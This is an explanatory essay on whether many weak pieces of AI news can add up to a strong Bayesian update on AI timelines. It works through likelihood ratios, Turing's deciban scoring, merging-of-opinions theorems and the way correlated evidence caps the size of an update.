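# Can many weak pieces of AI news add up to a strong update on AI timelines?

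## What makes an AI result weak evidence about timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over all the possible arrival dates, including very late ones, and the possibility that it never arrives. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how urgently, and forecasters revise them as new models, test scores and research findings come out. For arithmetical reasons, most individual pieces of news should move a timeline very little, even when they are true and important.

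A timeline means little until its milestone is defined. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work people do. In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and proven forecasters, defined it more precisely as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly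 40%, found by multiplying the medians together.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters gives this a 60% chance by January 2030 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The expert panel's 2050 is twenty years later, partly because the two groups disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events under different conditions.

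Forecasters spread their belief over many dates, but examples are easier to work through with only two hypotheses: a short-timeline hypothesis, on which the milestone arrives within a few years, and a long-timeline hypothesis, on which it takes decades.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and weight

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how much a probability should change on new evidence. Its most convenient form uses odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

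posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes this ratio as a measure of how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does.

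Suppose a forecaster thinks short timelines are 50% likely. A laboratory then announces a result that had a 60% chance of appearing this year if timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and the probability of short timelines rises to 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, but Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends them mainly because they give a better feel for how strong the evidence is. In base 2, the unit of weight is the bit. A ratio of 2 weighs one bit, the ratio of 1.5 above weighs about 0.58 bits, and a ratio of 1 weighs zero bits. *Odds technical explanation* gives the example of a probability that rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, an eightfold increase, so the evidence weighs three bits.

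Three bits is a lot by the standards of AI forecasting. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, reviewed the year's releases, including OpenAI's GPT-5. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He did not present this as a Bayesian calculation, but it implies that more than half a year of news gave a close observer a net likelihood ratio of 0.53, or a little under one bit of evidence against the early date.

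### Why a striking result can weigh little

Bayes' rule has no term for how impressive a result is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the inference depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods and not on how large or small each one is. Imagine that an AI system solves a famous problem, and that people with short timelines had given this a 3% chance for the year while people with long timelines had given it 2%. Both are astonished. The ratio is 1.5 all the same, exactly as in the humdrum 60/40 case, and a forecaster at 50% should again move to 60%. (Astonishment all round is also a reason to look for some third hypothesis on which the result was likely. With only two on the table, the rule cannot do that for anyone.)

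Something like this happened in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, three years earlier, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. The ratio of these figures, nearly 4, compares two groups' forecasts on one question. It isn't a likelihood ratio for short timelines over long ones, because the groups weren't divided by their views on timelines. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the Institute also found no correlation between how well people had forecast and how much existential risk they expected this century.

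A result is weak evidence if both the short-timeline and long-timeline camps expected it. Suppose a new model is about to be tested on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The short-timeline camp gives it a 90% chance of passing some score, and the long-timeline camp gives it 80%. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. That is 0.17 bits of evidence, which should move a forecaster from 50% to 52.9%. A failure would be less newsworthy but more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.2, or one half, which is a full bit of evidence and should move the same forecaster from 50% down to 33%.

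Much benchmark news resembles the first half of that example. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the *AI 2027* team and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. The joint essay expects AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and possibly in 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks AI companies were then reporting. Because both camps expect this, another high benchmark score does little to favor either view.

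### Why the camps agree about next year

A benchmark score from next spring would hardly bear on the long-run disagreements between the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor. The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where three of its authors tried to find near-term disagreements that they held strongly. To their surprise, they found none, although they disagreed wildly about the long run. The *AI 2027* team expects continuous progress until AI systems automate AI research itself, and a steep acceleration around then. Before that point, even they expect each automated step to leave some other step as the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to come from outside the technology, because it takes time to learn from real-world use and to get firms and institutions to change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced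 AI will spread slowly and that there are such "speed limits" on progress.

The same difficulty arises when forecasters disagree about the shape of a trend. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters dispute whether growth in this figure will speed up, and the AI Futures Project notes in its update that the answer can lead to vastly different predictions. Suppose one forecaster expects a doubling every four months indefinitely, while another expects the first doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. After one year, the first expects 3 doublings and the second about 3.4. After three years, the first expects 9 and the second about 22. One year's data would have to be very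 precise to distinguish 3 doublings from 3.4, and METR (2026) warns that many readers already overstate the precision of its measurements.

The 2026 expert survey shows the pattern in actual forecasts. When it opened in April, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The same groups expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already just above the public's median and not far below the other two. But because the three end-of-year forecasts were so close, the measurement did little to show whether 2028 or 2037 was the better guess.

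People who agree on a number can also explain it quite differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier wave of the same survey, in which some panellists attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble and others to the revenue they expected from AI agents. More data centres would be consistent with either explanation.

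Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found much the same over a full year of results. It scored 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, on their forecasts for five benchmarks. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate, with mean accuracy scores of -0.014 and +0.059 on a scale where individuals ranged from roughly -6 to 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, nine in ten respondents expected the milestone by 2040, so the "long" group included few people who thought it was many decades away.

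Epoch AI also explains why someone with long timelines might forecast high scores. Some people expect a long wait because they think capabilities will stall. Others expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks measure the distance to the milestone. A high score is real evidence against the first position but almost none against the second. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance quickly. Writing in AI as Normal Technology after the release of GPT-5, they said that disappointment with the model was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it. Their position is consistent, but news about capabilities can barely test it, so any real test has to come from evidence on adoption and real-world use.

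Some near-term results can still be strong evidence. The joint essay also forecast that strong AGI would probably not exist by early 2029 and that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science on their own. The second part turned out to be wrong in 2026, when AI systems proved long-open conjectures in mathematics. Both camps had agreed to the forecast, but the *AI 2027* camp wrote that it agreed "only barely", and two camps can both say "probably not" while giving quite different probabilities. The essay gives no percentages, so take invented ones as an illustration. If barely agreeing meant a 45% chance of being wrong, and the other camp would have said 10%, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and a forecaster who gave the *AI 2027* camp's view 50% should move to 82%.

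### The same result, read from different priors

Forecasters sometimes move in different directions on the same result, and they can be right to. This would not happen if they were weighing only two hypotheses and agreed on how likely the result was under each. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave the example of METR's time-horizon trend, which showed a doubling about every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had put 50% on AGI by 2027, and Lifland thought he was right to come down a little. Lifland himself was at 20 to 25% and stayed about there. He thought anyone at 10% or below should probably go up.

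This can be perfectly good Bayesian reasoning, because "not by 2027" is a bundle of different hypotheses. Say the trend had a 30% chance of appearing if AGI comes by 2027 (it is a bit slow for that), 50% if AGI comes in the decade or so afterwards, and 10% if it comes much later. Three forecasters who accept those figures, all of them made up, would update like this:

| Prior: by 2027 / next decade or so / much later | Overall chance of seeing the trend | New probability of AGI by 2027 |
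|---|---|---|
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 36% | 42% |
| 22% / 39% / 39% | 30% | 22% |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 20% | 15% |

The middle column determines the direction of the update. A result makes a hypothesis more probable when the result was more likely under that hypothesis than the forecaster thought it was overall. Kokotajlo's position resembles the top row because he put most of his remaining probability on dates soon after 2027, which fitted the trend better than AGI by 2027 did. In the bottom row, the trend is mainly evidence against the distant dates, so some of their probability shifts to AGI by 2027.

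The same split can occur within a single forecaster's distribution. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that the 2025 data should raise his probability of full research automation by 2033, because steady progress made the trend safer to extrapolate, even though the data lowered his probability for 2029. On balance he lowered the 2033 figure too, from 50% to 45%. Whether a result shortens timelines may therefore depend on the forecaster and the date in question.

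### From one result to many

Even a model that beats expectations may be weak evidence on its own. By early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he treats this as a small update, because some releases will be large jumps whatever the underlying pace of progress. He changed his mind after the next model, Opus 4.6, beat his expectations again.

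A second result adds its full weight to the first if the two are conditionally independent under both rival hypotheses, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. Two observations are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if, assuming H is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H). For example, a run of heads makes another head more likely when the coin's bias is unknown, but not when it is known. Two benchmark scores from the same model are usually not conditionally independent, because one strong model can produce both.

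A result like the benchmark pass above provides about a sixth of a bit of evidence, and the AI field now produces hundreds of results a year. Simply adding them up would lead to near-certainty within months, but the people who follow the field most closely have often updated by a bit or less in a year.

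## Can many weak observations add up to near-certainty?

They can, provided the observations are conditionally independent and the forecaster knows how likely each outcome is under each hypothesis. The weights of evidence can then be added together, and if the average weight in favour of the true hypothesis stays above some fixed positive amount, however small, the total eventually passes any chosen level of confidence. Codebreakers relied on this during the Second World War. But it can take a very long time, and anyone who counts only the favourable results will badly underestimate how long.

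### Turing's scores

Alan Turing led the section at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, that worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. The machine used three wheels from a set of eight, in any order, which made 336 arrangements possible. Turing invented a paper-and-pencil method called Banburismus that could, with luck, identify the right-hand wheel (Sandy Zabell, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, 2023). That left 42 arrangements, few enough for the codebreaking machines to test.

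Turing scored the evidence for this work in "decibans". A deciban is a tenth of a ban, the unit of weight when logarithms are in base 10, and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.26. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, judged in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that a deciban or half-deciban is about the smallest change in weight that human intuition can directly perceive. The benchmark pass in the previous section, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, weighs about half a deciban.

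Turing explained the arithmetic in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015 edition), a wartime paper that Britain declassified in 2012. In one example, the prior odds that a man died of heart failure are 1 to 4. Two thirds of heart-failure victims die in bed but only a quarter of other men do, so the fact that he died in bed scores 4.3 decibans. His bedroom was on the ground floor (10 decibans) and his father died of heart failure (3.8 decibans). The three scores total 18.1, and the prior odds count for minus 6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Turing could add the three scores only because he assumed conditional independence. He noted that real problems sometimes involved thousands of such factors.

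Another of his examples shows how counting only the favourable evidence can mislead. In a Vigenère cipher, every letter in a column is shifted along the alphabet by the same amount. To test a candidate shift, the codebreaker undoes it and scores each resulting letter by how common it is in English. One candidate turned a column of nine letters into C, Q, W, S, S, S, O, A and V. In half-decibans, the three S's together added 17, the O added 5 and the A added 7. But C and W subtracted 5 each, V subtracted 10 and the rare Q subtracted 26. The total was minus 17, or odds of about 7 to 1 against the candidate. A codebreaker who added up only the five favourable letters would have got odds of 28 to 1 in favour.

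### Why 31 hits become 600 observations

The same mistake is easy to make with AI news. Suppose each new model either beats expectations (a hit) or doesn't (a miss), and that a hit has a 55% chance if timelines are short and a 50% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio of a hit is then 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. Since 1.1 to the 31st power is about 19, a forecaster who starts at even odds might conclude that 31 hits make the odds of short timelines about 19 to 1, or 95%.

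Thirty-one hits in a row would do that, but even if timelines are short, the chance of such a run is about 1 in 110 million, because 45% of models will miss. Each miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. One hit and one miss together give 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is very slight evidence against short timelines, so only the small surplus of hits over misses favours them.

To find out how fast that surplus builds up, take the average weight per observation. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), a hit weighs 0.0953 and a miss weighs −0.1054. If timelines are short, the average is

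0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.005 nats

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 nats of evidence, so reaching them takes about 600 observations on average. By then the forecaster should have seen about 330 hits, compared with the 300 expected under the long-timeline hypothesis.

The general formula for this average is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i under the true hypothesis, qᵢ is its probability under the rival, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, calls it the expected weight of evidence, and recalls Turing pointing out to him in 1941 that it is never negative. It is zero only if every outcome that can occur has a likelihood ratio of 1. So new evidence should be expected to favour the truth, if only slightly. Turing used the quantity to judge, before anyone had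 done the work, how much Banburismus would be worth. He also noticed that when evidence is weak, the average weights under the two hypotheses are nearly equal and opposite, as Zabell relates. In the example, the average is −0.005 nats if timelines are in fact long, so it would take about as many observations to reach 20 to 1 in that direction.

The average is so much smaller than the weight of a hit because it depends on the square of the gap between the hypotheses. If the gap shrinks from five percentage points to two and a half, a hit weighs about half as much, but the number of observations needed quadruples. The table compares these two cases with the 90/80 benchmark from the previous section and with Good's example of telling a fair die from one that rolls a six a third of the time.

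| Chance of a hit: true hypothesis / rival | Hits in a row for odds of about 20 to 1 | Average weight per observation | Observations needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 50% | 31 | 0.005 nats | 600 |
| 52.5% / 50% | 61 | 0.00125 nats | 2,400 |
| 90% / 80% | 25 | 0.037 nats | 82 |
| 33% / 17% (the loaded die) | 4 | 0.082 nats | 36 |

Another of Turing's results gives a quick way to catch the error. If a hypothesis is false, the average likelihood ratio in its favour is exactly 1. In the 55/50 example, with long timelines true, the average is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. Good suggests using this result to check calculations. If a forecaster would score a strong release at 1.1, some other possible outcome, such as a weak release or a quiet quarter, must score below 1, or the ratios are wrong.

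The 600 is an average, and individual runs vary a great deal. When the total weight follows a bell curve, its variance is twice its mean, measured in nats. Turing worked this out too, and Good recalled that the spread in Banburismus was disconcertingly large. In the 55/50 example, the total after 600 observations has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so it has roughly a 12% chance of still favouring the wrong hypothesis. For a 95% chance of having odds of at least 20 to 1, the forecaster would need about 2,100 observations.

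Even so, counting the misses doesn't explain why close followers of AI have often updated by one bit or less in a year. The 90/80 benchmark is worth 0.053 bits on average, about a third as much as a pass. Three hundred independent results of that kind would still come to about 16 bits, or odds of roughly 60,000 to 1. Much of the explanation is probably that AI results are not independent, which is the subject of the next section, but other things limit how far even independent results can add up.

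### Where the sum fails

Observations with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 provide no evidence, however many there are. If two camps give the same probability to every benchmark score, no number of scores can support one camp over the other. This is roughly why benchmark scores can barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The total can also stay small if each new observation carries less weight than the last. Suppose a source provides half a nat of evidence on average in its first year, and the amount halves every year after that. Its average total will never exceed one nat, which is enough to move even odds to about 2.7 to 1. This might happen with a benchmark as scores approach the maximum and both camps come to expect every new model to pass.

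Small errors in the ratios are a more serious problem, because they accumulate just as real evidence does. Suppose a forecaster scores sixty results at 1.05 each when the correct ratio for all of them is 1.00. The product should be 1, but the forecaster gets 1.05⁶⁰, which is almost 19. Starting from even odds, the forecaster would end up 95% confident even though the results provided no evidence. Each error is only about a fifth of a deciban, well below what Good thought a person could perceive. If the errors went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and sixty of them would typically distort the odds by a factor of only about 1.5. But a forecaster who finds one story about AI slightly too persuasive will tend to make the same mistake with the others.

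More data won't correct this kind of error. In the 55/50 example, suppose the forecaster's 50% estimate for the long-timeline world, which nobody has observed, is too low, and hits occur 55% of the time there too. Every observation then has a true ratio of 1 and favors neither timeline. Because of that five-point error, the forecaster's running total still reaches 20 to 1 after about 600 observations and keeps climbing.

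Turing's ratios were much safer because he could measure them. He had a count of a thousand letters of English, in which E appeared 116 times and Q twice. Forecasters can't count how often a piece of news appears in worlds with short timelines and in worlds with long ones, so they have to rely on judgement. Turing also warned that there may always be theories nobody has yet suggested. In the published discussion of Good's *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Herman Rubin said more bluntly that in practice the model is never correct. A slightly wrong model may do little harm over ten observations, but over a thousand its errors can add up and outweigh the evidence.

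A forecaster who gets fifty independent observations a year at the 55/50 rate needs twelve years to collect 600. If the hypothesis is that the milestone will arrive within a few years, the forecaster will know whether the milestone arrived long before collecting them all. Even if such weak evidence is sound, it may come too late to help anyone prepare.

### Will people who see the same news come to agree?

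People who start with very different beliefs should, it seems, come to agree as evidence accumulates. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it for two people, P and Q, who watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. If Q gives probability zero to every event that P does, then Q should be certain that their forecasts will "merge", meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero as the data come in. For P to be certain of this too, P must also give probability zero to every event that Q does. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this two-way condition as agreement on what events are possible. *The Contributions of David Blackwell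 to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes the people who will agree as rational and "not too opinionated".

This looks encouraging for timeline disputes, because the milestone's arrival is one of the events in the stream. Two forecasters who meet the condition should expect their predictions of its date to converge, as well as their predictions of benchmark scores.

The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it covers entire infinite histories. Suppose one person is certain that hits occur 55% of the time and another is certain of 50%. Both think every finite run of hits and misses is possible, yet they never merge, because neither will change their forecast whatever happens. If each had given the other's view even a 1% chance, they would eventually merge, though slowly. If the 55% view is right, the person who gave it a 1% chance would need about 1,500 observations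 on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects about 11% heads and the other about 89%. (Because the coin's bias is fixed, a related theorem, rather than Blackwell and Dubins's own, guarantees agreement here.) After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities for events across all future tosses still differ by up to 0.23, down from 0.99. AI forecasters could likewise agree closely about the next model well before they agree about the next twenty years.

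Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proved a version of the theorem that starts from the forecasts themselves. Either two forecasters' predictions will converge, or at least one forecaster will be discredited. So if two people keep disagreeing widely about timelines for long enough, their track records should eventually discredit at least one of them, but only if both keep giving probabilities for events that get resolved.

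*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people who are slightly unsure how to read the signals they receive may never agree about the underlying fact they wanted to learn, even though they come to agree about how often each signal will appear in future.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster expects 70% of new models to beat expectations if timelines are short, and another expects 72%. Each is confident of that figure to within half a point, but allows a tiny chance that the share of models beating expectations has nothing to do with timelines. In the long run, the share turns out to be 70%. The first forecaster concludes that timelines are short. The second sees that 70% is outside the expected range, decides that the share is uninformative, and returns to their original view. They now agree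 that 70% of future models will beat expectations, but still disagree about timelines. In the paper's version, if the two people start with probabilities of one third and two thirds, they end up at least about a third apart. This remains true however small their doubts become, as long as the two ranges don't overlap. Each person also expects the disagreement to last, because each is nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other won't.

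Whether the two people still agree depends on how quickly their probabilities fall off for more surprising frequencies. If the probabilities fall off very steeply, as in a bell curve, small doubts barely affect agreement. If they fall off slowly, as they often do when people are unsure of the model itself, the disagreement can be permanent. Unfortunately for timeline forecasting, it is usually more reasonable to let them fall off slowly.

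It also means that more hits don't always produce more confidence. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the detector was faulty. If AI systems passed benchmark after benchmark and the milestone still hadn't arrived, a sensible forecaster would begin to doubt that the benchmarks measured progress towards it.

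When the doubts are small enough, the permanent disagreement takes a long time to appear, and the same paper proves that beliefs can stay very close for long stretches before then. In the invented example, it would take tens of thousands of results to distinguish 70% from 72% with any precision, and until then both forecasters would treat the tally as evidence for short timelines. Real disputes about timelines usually involve much larger doubts about what benchmark scores mean, and another hundred scores won't remove them. Evidence from outside the benchmarks might remove them, such as data on whether the models that do best on tests also do best in actual jobs.

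## Why can't the likelihood ratios of related results be multiplied?

By the time a second result arrives, a forecaster already knows the first. If both come from the same burst of progress, the second was partly predictable and adds less information. The separate likelihood ratios leave this out, but the chain rule of probability includes it:

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H and A)

Writing this out for short and for long timelines, and dividing one by the other, gives the ratio for the pair:

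joint ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given that A has happened

A third result needs a ratio that takes both A and B as given, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* sets out the full product for any number of results. For conditionally independent results, the earlier ones drop out of the later terms, which leaves the plain product of the separate ratios. (With related results the shortcut can still be right by luck, if the relationship happens to change the joint probability by the same factor under both hypotheses.)

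In 1999 an English jury heard this error at the trial of Sally Clark, whom it convicted of murdering her two baby sons. The prosecution's expert, Sir Roy Meadow, put the chance of one unexplained infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He then assumed that the two deaths were independent and squared the figure to get 1 in 73 million, as the Open University's *The statistical evidence* explains. The Royal Statistical Society called this "in general, statistically invalid", according to the Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark*, because genes or surroundings can make a second death in the same family much more likely. Community Care's *Expert confounds Meadow's maths* reports that the statistician Colin Aitken later put the increase at eightfold. With his figure, the chain rule gives 1/8,543 × 8/8,543, or about 1 in 9 million. That is still only half of a likelihood ratio, and the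 other half is also very small because double murders of infants are very rare. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003 because of new medical evidence, and LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a solicitors' digest of cases, notes that the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for doing so.

### Ten successes from one trend

AI results often have a common cause, a single fact that produces several of them. The pace of progress is an obvious candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of fast progress is 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.4 if they are long. AI systems then take a series of tests, passing each with probability 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.5 if it isn't. The results are otherwise independent.

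For a single success, the probabilities are

short timelines: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

long timelines: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.66, or about 1.24. If ten tests succeed, multiplying their ratios gives (0.82/0.66)^10, or about 8.8, which would move a forecaster from 50% to 90%.

But the first success also raises the probability of a fast trend, from 80% to 88% if timelines are short and from 40% to 55% if they are long. A second success is then 85% likely if timelines are short and 72% likely if they are long, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.19. By the tenth success, a fast trend is almost certain under both hypotheses, so the probability of another success is nearly 90% under each, and the ratio is 1.003.

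The joint ratio for all ten can also be worked out directly:

short timelines: 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.2791

long timelines: 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1401

This gives 1.99, which should move the forecaster from 50% to 67%.

| Successes in a row | Separate ratios multiplied | Correct joint ratio | Probability of short timelines, from 50%: multiplied / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 55% / 55% |
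| 2 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 61% / 60% |
| 5 | 2.96 | 1.88 | 75% / 65% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 1.99 | 90% / 67% |
| 20 | 77 | just under 2 | 99% / 67% |

The error is too small to notice after two successes, so a forecaster who checks the method on a couple of results will find nothing wrong with it.

No number of successes can take the correct ratio past 2. To see why, let x be how many times likelier the whole body of evidence is if the trend is fast than if it isn't. The joint ratio is then

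(0.8x + 0.2) / (0.4x + 0.6)

For one success, x is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and for ten it is about 357. As x grows without limit, the joint ratio approaches 0.8/0.4, or 2, which is the ratio a forecaster would use after learning for certain that the trend was fast. Ten successes are overwhelming evidence that the trend is fast, but a fast trend is only modest evidence about timelines.

In the terms of LessWrong's *Screening off*, the trend "screens off" the tests from timelines, which means that once someone knows the trend, the test results add no information about when the milestone will arrive. The same holds for any results that bear on timelines only through one underlying fact, so together they can't be stronger evidence about timelines than knowing that fact for certain would be.

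The joint ratio also has a lower limit: a long run of failures would push x towards zero and the ratio towards 0.2/0.6, or one third. But a single failure after nine successes lowers the correct joint ratio only from 1.99 to 1.94, because the trend is already almost certain. A forecaster who multiplies separate ratios would go from 7.1 to 3.7, overreacting to an isolated failure as well as to good news.

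### Getting past the cap

The cap is 2 because the forecaster judges a fast trend to be twice as likely if timelines are short. Someone who gives a fast trend only a 10% chance under long timelines has a cap of 8. These two forecasters could follow the same news for a year, agree completely that the trend is fast, and still update by amounts that differ by a factor of four, because they disagree about how often fast progress like this stalls before the milestone.

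Real trends can also have more than two possible speeds. A long run of results shows roughly how fast the trend is, and the limit on their combined likelihood ratio is how much more probable that speed was under short timelines than under long ones. The limit might be 1.5 for a brisk but unremarkable pace, and 20 for a pace that people with long timelines had thought almost impossible. So a year of related results can justify a large update if the speed they establish is surprising enough to one side. The number of results matters mainly because more results make the forecaster surer of the speed.

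Otherwise, only evidence about some other fact can push the update past the cap. An example is whether firms that adopt AI hand over whole jobs to it. If this second fact also has a likelihood ratio of 2, and is conditionally independent of the trend, then certainty about both gives a combined ratio of 4.

### How many observations is a related set worth?

The effective number of observations is how many independent observations would carry as much information as a given set of related ones. A standard statistical formula gives it for the simplest case. Suppose n measurements of the same quantity are equally noisy, and the noise in every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If σ² is the variance of the noise in one measurement, the average of all n has a noise variance of

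σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent measurements would have a noise variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Averaging removes the noise unique to each measurement but leaves the noise they share.

| Correlation of the noise | 10 observations are worth | 100 observations are worth | Ceiling |
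|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred observations are worth about two, and the last ninety add very little to the first ten.

The r in this formula is the correlation that remains once the hypothesis is fixed. If benchmark scores rise together only because timelines are short, their shared rise is evidence for short timelines. The formula discounts what the scores share for other reasons, such as a lenient grader or a single strong model behind several of them. It also assumes that every pair of results is equally correlated, but two scores from one model are usually more strongly correlated than scores from two laboratories. How strongly AI results are correlated in practice has to be measured, which the next section discusses.

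Even tiny correlations between results can prevent very weak evidence from adding up to a strong update. In the previous section's 55/50 example, reaching odds of 20 to 1 took about 600 independent results. With a correlation of just 0.01, an endless supply of results is worth about 100 independent ones. That is half a nat of evidence, enough to move even odds to about 1.6 to 1. A correlation of 0.01 would arise if something unrelated to timelines, such as how cautious the published expectations were that year, typically shifted the hit rate by five percentage points. The hit rates predicted by the two hypotheses also differ by five points, so no number of results would let a forecaster reliably tell the hypotheses apart.

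The formula is only approximate for the ten successes above. Their correlation is about 0.17 under either hypothesis, so by the formula they are worth 3.9 independent results, but their actual weight as evidence was equal to 3.2. The figures differ because the formula describes the precision of an average, and a particular run of outcomes can provide more or less evidence than that precision suggests.

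### When dependence makes evidence stronger

Multiplying separate ratios can also undercount the evidence. Suppose a model gets a high score on a benchmark that may be contaminated, with test questions leaked into the model's training data. The chance of contamination is 50% whether timelines are short or long. If the benchmark is contaminated, the chance of a high score is 90% under either timeline. If it is clean, the chance is 60% under short timelines and 20% under long ones.

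Before anyone checks for contamination, the high score has a probability of 0.75 under short timelines and 0.55 under long ones, a ratio of 1.36. Suppose an auditor then runs a perfect check and finds no leak. A clean benchmark is equally likely under both hypotheses, so this finding alone has a ratio of 1, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1.36. But given the high score, the clean check has a ratio of 2.2, so the correct joint ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. A forecaster who started at 50% on short timelines should therefore be at 75% instead of 58%.

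The same thing happens in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), which models an instrument whose reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. In one example, a positive report from an instrument with a 50% chance of being reliable raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. By the paper's formula, then learning that the instrument is reliable would raise it to 75%.

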